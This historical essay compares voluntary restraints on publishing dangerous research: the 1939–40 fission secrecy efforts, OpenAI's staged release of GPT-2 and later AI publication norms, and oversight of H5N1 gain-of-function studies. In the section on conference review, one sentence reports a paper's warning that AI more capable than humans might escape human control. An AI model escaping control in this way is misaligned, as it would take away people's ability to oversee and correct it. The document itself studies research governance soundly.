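Physicists faced these problems shortly before the Second World War. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might release enough energy to power or destroy a city.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935, Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.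 They also suspected he wanted money, because he had patented his ideas.

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, as was Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and the city's leading nuclear physicist. Szilard recalled in his memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi's response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

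On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French team, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals and that he would send a cable if they reached a conclusion, but he did not ask Joliot-Curie to withhold anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March it published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

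According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia University, was doing a similar experiment at the time. But people who kept quiet may not appear in a count of known experiments. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed the same effect in 1939 and at first vowed to tell nobody. He confided in colleagues only after war broke out, when he feared that Germany was working on a bomb.

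The Columbia physicists had also found the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then met Fermi in Washington and urged him to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's decision and arranged for the journal to delay printing. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference, but Fermi's lasted only until the three men heard about the French paper.

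Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought that Columbia could put pressure on Joliot by continuing to withhold its results, because the Americans could read his work while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

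While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to recruit others. On 31 March, the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan would work but agreed to go along with it. A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, and the organisers recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*.

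Joliot's team replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. It then said it had decided to publish, for which Weart lists several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, but that nuclear power was closer, and they might lose funding for it if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially since the only people they knew to be promoting it were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

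The Carnegie team had published its observation that uranium emits some neutrons seconds after fission, though too few to sustain a chain reaction. Science Service, an American news agency, made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the French discovery merely confirmed this work. To Joliot's team, it looked as if the Americans were already publishing the secret.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, similarly attributes Joliot's refusal to an American letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before everyone had joined the agreement. Joliot gave a broader reason when he wrote to Szilard on 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question.

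Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. Szilard believed that a misunderstanding had influenced this decision. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at Illinois, about the Columbia results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. When Rabi visited Illinois, Goldhaber discussed the results with him only because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group, but Rabi concluded that they had leaked.

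The French paper of 22 April estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, closer to Columbia's estimate of about two, which the *Physical Review* had printed a week earlier. But the higher French number made a chain reaction look more likely. Weart credits the paper with prompting physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which led to official research programmes, and he thinks it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

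The Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard* attributes the collapse largely to Joliot's refusal. That is broadly right, but the Americans were also divided. Fermi had wanted to publish as soon as the first French paper appeared, and others at Columbia considered secrecy futile and improper. Joliot's refusal gave them a strong argument for publishing, which they already preferred.

### The second attempt

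When war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly continued. That July, Szilard had told Joliot that physicists might still create "a second line of defense" if more dangerous questions arose. In February 1940, he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the editor to delay it. To put pressure on the government, he also let officials know through Albert Einstein that the paper would appear unless they took an interest.

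Szilard had noticed that secrecy was hardest on young physicists who had not yet made their names, and he proposed paying them extra for not publishing. The government committee on uranium took no action. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as much as they thought necessary.

That spring, Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, so it could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. This time, however, Pegram sided with Szilard. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course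 of the war.

Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, nearly published something equally important. In May he sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner did not realise it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, but on 15 June two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the same process. They had not seen the connection between their work and fission, and were not trying to defy anyone.

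Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organise a more effective system. Smyth dates Breit's proposal for a censorship committee to an April meeting of the US National Research Council, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of the subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors, who sent him doubtful papers. He usually circulated these to the other members, and the subcommittee told the editors which ones to hold back. The withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The arrangement was voluntary, but within a few weeks it had stopped sensitive fission research from appearing in American journals.

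The war was probably the main reason this attempt succeeded. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then defeating France. The war had also reduced the number of people who had to agree. British and French physicists were already withholding their work, so Breit needed only the Americans.

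Nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, so Breit could have papers checked at the journals and didn't need every physicist to recognise a dangerous result. A reviewer who knew about Turner's prediction could have seen what McMillan and Abelson missed. Authors also lost less by withholding because their priority was preserved. But Weisskopf's plan of 1939 had already included delayed printing and a record of who came first, so neither can have been enough without wider agreement. Breit also had the standing of a national scientific body behind him, whereas the French had thought they were dealing with two refugees.

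It is hard to know how long a purely voluntary system would have lasted. Smyth reports that most physicists soon moved into war work, and the committee had almost no papers left to review. By then the government was paying for much of the research, and colleagues' expectations were no longer the scientists' only reason for restraint.

### Whether the silence alerted Soviet physicists

Outsiders could see that American physicists had stopped publishing. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

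The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he urged Stalin in a letter to restart Soviet nuclear research. A New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* describes the episode but adds that it is unclear whether the letter made a difference by itself.

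Soviet leaders had better evidence of the British and American nuclear efforts than the absence of published papers. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that spies reported on these efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and that the reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists.

Soviet physicists had also learned a great deal before the silence began. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway describes papers that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton began writing in 1939 about the conditions for a chain reaction, including an unpublished estimate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of fissionable material. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov's letter, the physicist V.A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise military work on uranium. He based his case, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's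 Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), on recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

The silence alerted at least one capable physicist, Flerov, but there is little evidence that it started the Soviet project. It also revealed much less than the missing papers would have. Flerov could infer that the Americans were working on a bomb, but not that carbon would work in a reactor or that a reactor would make plutonium.

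## Attempts to start the norm among AI researchers

AI researchers began arguing about secrecy before they had a discovery as alarming as fission. In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. A year later, 26 people, several of them from OpenAI, published the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brundage and colleagues suggested exploring approaches such as assessing the risks of some papers before publication, letting customers use a system without seeing how it works, and sharing certain results only within a trusted group. They did not say which results to withhold, and they doubted that limits on sharing code would ever fully work, because some people would ignore them and well-funded attackers could steal the code.

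OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. Shevlane writes in his doctoral study, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, that no other prominent lab was publicly arguing this at the time. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told him that "talk is cheap" and that changing publication norms was harder than saying somebody should.

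### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's chance to act came with GPT-2, a language model it developed in 2018 and trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 produced a coherent news story that quoted an invented biologist from La Paz. Staff who tried it also got fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Some urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections that November.

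A senior member of OpenAI gave Shevlane two further reasons for withholding it. He thought researchers should start changing their publication norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, so they would be ready when the norms mattered. He had also seen Google researchers mention "realistic, long articles" as an exciting application of a similar system. He expected Google to release such models in the usual way, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion first.

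OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew other groups could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications.

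In May, OpenAI began calling this a "staged release" and shared the two largest versions privately with partners studying misuse. It made progressively larger versions public over nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version | What OpenAI said about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | The full model could help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
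| May | 345 million | Many groups could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | Outside partners were studying misuse, and their findings would affect the next release |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse so far |

Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to get attention. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. Another critic joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because its error score on Wikipedia text was 0.8 better than the previous record. The number was right, but OpenAI reported a far larger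 gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the same kind of score fell from 99 to 8.6.

Shevlane explains that the accusation of hype came easily because a powerful new capability brings its inventors credit as well as creating a risk. A lab that calls its work dangerous therefore also appears to be calling it a breakthrough. University researchers already resented how well industry labs publicised their papers. Szilard's patents had aroused a similar suspicion. Anyone who campaigns for withholding by setting an example will have this problem, because they have to draw attention to the importance of what they withhold.

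### Copies of GPT-2

In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a set of similar models trained specifically to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers needed them to develop ways of detecting fake text. He still kept the largest Grover model off the internet at first, since releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". His precautions were weak. Researchers could get the model by emailing him, and he then looked up their names online. His team also published the kind of training code that OpenAI had held back.

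Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours and used roughly $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and described the possible misuses in detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that the case could set a precedent for more powerful systems. Leahy immediately changed his mind because he did not want to be famous as the first person to break the norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

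In August, OpenAI could still say that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Within days, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, put one online that performed about as well. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing, but most of it went on unnecessary attempts, and Gokaslan thought a careful person could do it for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. Neither group discussed its plans with OpenAI's policy team, though the Brown students had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply.

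All these projects trained their models on Google's cloud computing service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work done on its chips, because this would advertise how well the chips handled large models. The Google team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about the company giving out dangerous computing power. A few months later, other researchers at Google trained a chatbot and withheld its weights, citing concerns about safety and bias. One department of a company can therefore undermine a withholding norm while another follows it.

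Shevlane calls OpenAI's policy a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a model comparable to GPT-2 by four to seven months. In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It reported speaking to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and found these conversations awkward because they involved trade secrets and it often did not know whom to contact.

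The evidence about harm was mixed. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had chosen the best samples. That made OpenAI more cautious. But by November, further tests had shown that people found the full model only slightly more credible than the version already available, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 rather than 6.72. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay had worked, that the danger had been small, or that OpenAI had missed the misuse. OpenAI said it was completing its original plan, but its senior member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release.

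### Whether OpenAI was a norm entrepreneur

Crootof (2019) argued in the Lawfare article *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that OpenAI's "efforts as a norm entrepreneur" had already influenced others. Her examples included Leahy, the Grover team, and two companies, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, that had limited their own releases. Crootof, a law professor, had co-written the 2018 report, and OpenAI had thanked her for commenting on a draft of its GPT-2 announcement. Her article appeared in late October but does not mention the Brown or Salesforce releases.

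OpenAI meant to be a norm entrepreneur in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, since it tried to change what researchers considered proper and accepted ridicule for it. There is less evidence that it persuaded anyone. An employee of Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release a bigger model before OpenAI did, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from GPT-2. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but withheld the weights. Shevlane's source at OpenAI attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity. Leahy came to believe in the norm, but someone outside OpenAI convinced him.

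Finnemore and Sikkink expected respect for peers and fear of criticism to drive a norm after its tipping point. In 2019, these motives evidently influenced a few groups even though the norm had not reached a tipping point. But most of these groups had not accepted a rule they could apply to their next model. They were following OpenAI's timetable, which ended when OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

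Salesforce's behaviour is better evidence that expectations had begun to change. The company thought it had to justify releasing a model, whereas in 2018 researchers had needed an excuse for withholding one. Before publishing its language model CTRL, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. It then defended its decision at length, arguing that other researchers needed the model to combat misuse and that self-regulation by scientists was inadequate. American officials had similarly felt obliged to explain why they would not give up landmines.

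The largest corporate labs also held back some models because they considered them risky. Besides Google's chatbot, Shevlane lists a Microsoft language model with 17 billion parameters and a Facebook poker program that could have helped people cheat online. He thinks companies found restraint easier than universities did because they review papers internally and can give their staff orders. A university has little power to stop a researcher from publishing, and the field is scattered, with nearly 500 organisations contributing to a single major conference in 2020. But managers can use the same power for other purposes. In 2020, Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. The company said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected it wanted to suppress criticism.

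### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI offered a platform that did not belong to a single lab. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played an imaginary company's review board, deciding whether to publish breakthroughs such as systems that generate realistic video or find software flaws. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported the views of 20 AI researchers who answered a short survey afterwards. One group thought openness was best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific and did not give the size of each group, so the survey shows only that people who cared enough to discuss the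 question disagreed.

The researchers had good reason to want common rules, since a careful researcher could suffer without them. The Partnership on AI described how a competitor might launch a similar system while that researcher delayed release, or a conference might reject a paper because its authors would not publish their data. Someone who kept a discovery quiet might also lose credit for it, since AI researchers had no equivalent of the delayed printing that Breit's committee had arranged for physicists. They also could not simply copy coordinated disclosure from computer security, because no one can issue a fix for people's readiness to believe a fake video.

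After two years of consultation, the Partnership on AI published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to disclose more about their work in their papers and to make it normal to discuss the work's consequences. It asked research leaders to review possible harms earlier in a project and to praise staff who identified them. It asked conferences and journals to consider in peer review whether authors had engaged with the consequences, and to set up a separate process for judging risk. That process could in principle lead a journal to refuse a dangerous paper, but none of the six recommendations was for researchers to withhold anything.

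### What researchers said they would accept

A larger survey suggests that many researchers would have accepted more than this. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least some questions. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. One question was whether research institutions "should practice pre-publication review" of work that had some chance of causing harm. Fifty-nine per cent agreed, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat.

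The proposal was fairly demanding as worded. Zhang and colleagues defined the review as a discussion that included the lead and senior authors, lasted at least an hour and could lead to real decisions, such as not publishing parts of the research. They also told respondents to consider how much of researchers' time it would take. Still, a respondent could support such discussions while expecting nearly all of them to end in publication.

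In the survey, 84 per cent of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had published its methods and withheld its model, so it had broken the part of the openness norm with less support. But the other 78 per cent did not necessarily approve of withholding models for safety, because another possible answer was that researchers should share unless they had a very strong reason not to. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and had less influential publication records on average. The survey may therefore be weaker evidence of the views of the senior people who decide what a lab releases.

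### Impact statements at conferences

NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, had more power over researchers than the Partnership on AI because they needed it to accept their papers. In 2018, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers make authors discuss the harms of their work as well as the benefits. In 2019, critics attacked several NeurIPS papers on ethical grounds, including one that generated a picture of a person's face from their voice. The organisers responded by requiring a "broader impact statement" in every paper submitted in 2020. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them, and a bad statement was not a reason for rejection. Separately, reviewers could refer a paper to ethics specialists, whose opinion could affect whether the conference accepted it.

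About 90 per cent of the papers discussed their impact rather than claiming an exemption, and the statements averaged seven sentences. Many authors complied without enthusiasm. In a survey quoted by Shevlane, one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", although others said the exercise made them think. A researcher who worked on general methods for training neural networks told Shevlane that authors stuck to safe topics such as climate change because they did not want to annoy the reviewers judging their papers.

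In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, such as disinformation or surveillance. They could put this discussion anywhere in the paper. The conference also recruited 105 ethics reviewers. By April 2022, several other leading conferences, including ICML, ICLR, CVPR and the main language processing conferences, were encouraging or requiring authors to discuss ethics or risks, and some also had ethics reviewers. Discussing possible harms had thus become a normal part of submitting a paper within about two years.

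The conferences did not make withholding normal. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS examined 13 papers in 2020, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 it rejected one on ethical grounds, while turning down nearly 7,000 for academic reasons. It accepted eight others on condition that the authors revised them. One of these described a way to identify chess players from their style of play. The method might also work on other kinds of behaviour, such as writing, and the authors had presented chess as a test case for a general method. After the review, they added a section arguing that studying identification in a harmless game would help people understand the risks elsewhere, and NeurIPS accepted the paper.

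Review could discourage authors from raising serious risks. In a paper submitted to ICLR in 2022, the authors warned that AI more capable than humans might escape human control. A reviewer asked them to address the implications of their own paper more carefully. The authors then deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative effects.

Shevlane argues that conferences are badly suited to controlling dangerous research. Most papers make small improvements to general methods, so reviewers can rarely connect one to a particular harm. Rejection is too severe a penalty to use often. The papers that most advance AI may also be the ones that most worry safety researchers, and a conference that turned away its best work would lose its purpose. Unlike the journals that worked with Breit's committee, a conference often can't keep a paper secret by rejecting it, because the authors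 have already put it online.

OpenAI delayed its paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, because it worried that the paper would advance AI capabilities more than safety. The paper won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS in 2020.

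## Gain-of-function research: redaction, moratorium and state control

A conference like NeurIPS can only judge finished research, but the US government funds a large share of the world's research on dangerous viruses, so it can stop a project before it begins. The fiercest arguments over that power concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new species. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from a University of Minnesota centre on infectious disease, gives the usual reasons for such work: to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks. Critics worry that someone could use a published paper to make an altered virus deliberately, or that one could escape from a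 laboratory, which withholding the paper would not prevent.

### The rules biologists wrote for themselves

American biologists began writing rules after October 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to several public figures. The government spent billions of dollars on biodefence, much of it on pathogen research, and Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to oversee dual-use work. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from *Nature* in 2012, scientists were anxious to show they could police themselves. In 2003 Parney Albright, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, warned them to devise a process before the public demanded that the government do it for them.

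Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the National Academies panel, and its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, which biologists nicknamed the "seven deadly sins". These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The panel wanted scientists to review such experiments rather than give them up.

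The panel also called for a national advisory board. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 and swore in its members in June 2005. They came from biology, medicine, law and national security. The board was formally independent, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, managed and supported it.

In 2007 the board proposed that researchers largely govern themselves. They would watch for risks in their own and their colleagues' projects, perhaps with help from their institutions' existing safety committees. The board asked the government to write guidelines and a code of conduct so that people would report risks at the start of a project, and to plan how to communicate sensitive results, including by restricted publication. Little came of this, because scientists resisted cumbersome new practices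 and officials did not insist. David Fidler, a professor of international law, said that when it came to regulating research, "we tended to back off".

The board had meanwhile reviewed a few papers at the NIH's request. The first two, in 2005, described efforts to resurrect the influenza virus that killed millions after the First World War. The board recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later became its acting chair, came to wish the board had taken longer, because the papers raised many of the questions that would divide it six years later.

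### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that began devastating flocks in 1997. It rarely infected people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily between people, and scientists were unsure whether it ever could. In 2006, an NIH panel called for experiments to find out. The NIH then funded several, including projects led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. The experiments fell into at least two of the Fink report's categories. But Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety while dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

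By 2011 both teams had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. Fouchier described his results in ominous terms at a conference in Malta that September. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

On 12 October, couriers began delivering the two manuscripts to eight members of the NSABB, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. On 21 November, after hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but redact the methods and detailed data. Only approved scientists and health officials would receive the redacted material. The board had never recommended a restriction before.

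Board members explained their reasons in an article in *Science* in January 2012, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare, but that publishing the details was unnecessary and might help a person, organisation or government make such a virus. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first considered redaction a slippery slope, but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

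The advice was not binding. The US health department passed it to the authors and journals, announced it on 20 December, and began trying to set up a secure way to share the details. On 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They stopped experiments that would make dangerous H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and stopped work with the viruses they had already made. The journals held the papers back in the meantime. The moratorium lasted far longer than 60 days. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* in February 2013 that it had ended the month before.

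The World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Most of the 22 participants were academic influenza researchers, and some were directly involved in the work. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, and learned that the altered viruses had not necessarily killed the ferrets, which had been unclear to some of them. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and preferred to have them published in full after a review of laboratory safety and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

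The NIH then asked its advisory board, the NSABB, to reconsider. The board met on 29 and 30 March, read revised manuscripts and questioned the authors, reportedly spending two hours on Fouchier. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told members that the government could not quickly build a system for sharing the details selectively. They therefore had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all.

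The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, because he had used a less harmful hybrid virus. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons.

| Question | The majority's view | The minority's view of Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the information? | Probably not, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly harmful and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the virus spread between ferrets and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain |
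| Would it help to protect the public? | It could improve the monitoring of wild viruses and the choice of vaccine strains | Not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch them |
| Would redaction damage international cooperation? | Yes, because other countries might think that the United States was keeping useful health data to itself | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of releasing the data were still unlikely to come soon |

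The two sides disagreed more about one virus than about whether to keep some research secret. The majority said Fouchier should leave out any information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly harmful and airborne. Both sides wanted the government to create a permanent way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them.

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required him to get an export licence for it.

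### Why redaction failed

The board gave up redaction largely because nobody could carry it out. Keim and several other members still thought controlled access was the best option in principle, and he said that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy. Some members may also have changed their minds about the danger, because they had learned more about the ferrets and seen unpublished evidence on how the virus was evolving in nature. But David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he saw no new data that made the virus look less dangerous.

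The review also came too late. By October 2011 the viruses existed, the researchers had written their papers, and an audience in Malta had heard the main result. Redaction by then could protect only the details, and it deprived the researchers of credit for years of work that the government had asked for. If the NIH had adopted the board's 2007 proposals, someone might have raised the problem before the experiments began, when they would have been much easier to change.

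Restricted sharing also needed a lawful channel, and none existed. The participants in Geneva asked who would qualify to see the details, which organisation would decide, and how that organisation would keep the details confidential once laboratories around the world had them. Collins told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws were obstacles. An AI company that shares a paper or a data file would face the same problems, though they are smaller for a company that keeps a model on its own servers.

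Even a working channel might not have kept the redacted details secret. Both teams had used well-known techniques, and the Geneva participants thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work them out. Casadevall had used much the same fact to argue for redaction, reasoning that work others could easily repeat was dangerous to publish. Both arguments can be right, because redaction, like withholding code, mainly hinders people with less skill.

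Redaction was meant to protect the public, but it also conflicted with a new international agreement that had the same purpose. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had long sent virus samples abroad, but Indonesia stopped in 2007 because it feared that its people would be unable to afford the resulting vaccines. After years of negotiation, every WHO member had agreed in 2011 that countries would share their viruses and that the recipients would share the benefits. To officials in Indonesia, redaction looked like a plan to withhold the results.

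Finally, the reviewers depended on the NIH, which had paid for the experiments, ran the board and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending the NIH, but said he followed his conscience in voting for publication. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, complained in a leaked letter that the March presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. The NIH official who directed the board disagreed. None of this proves that dependence on the NIH changed the vote, but it gave the losing side grounds to distrust the result.

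### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

On 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting, the government announced that federal agencies would have to identify and monitor risky projects they funded. The policy moved review to an earlier stage, as the board had wanted in 2007. It applied only to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and Keim objected that it did not require reviewers with no stake in the research.

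Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories then turned attention from misuse to escapes. In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked already-funded researchers to pause voluntarily. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals likely to create especially dangerous pathogens.

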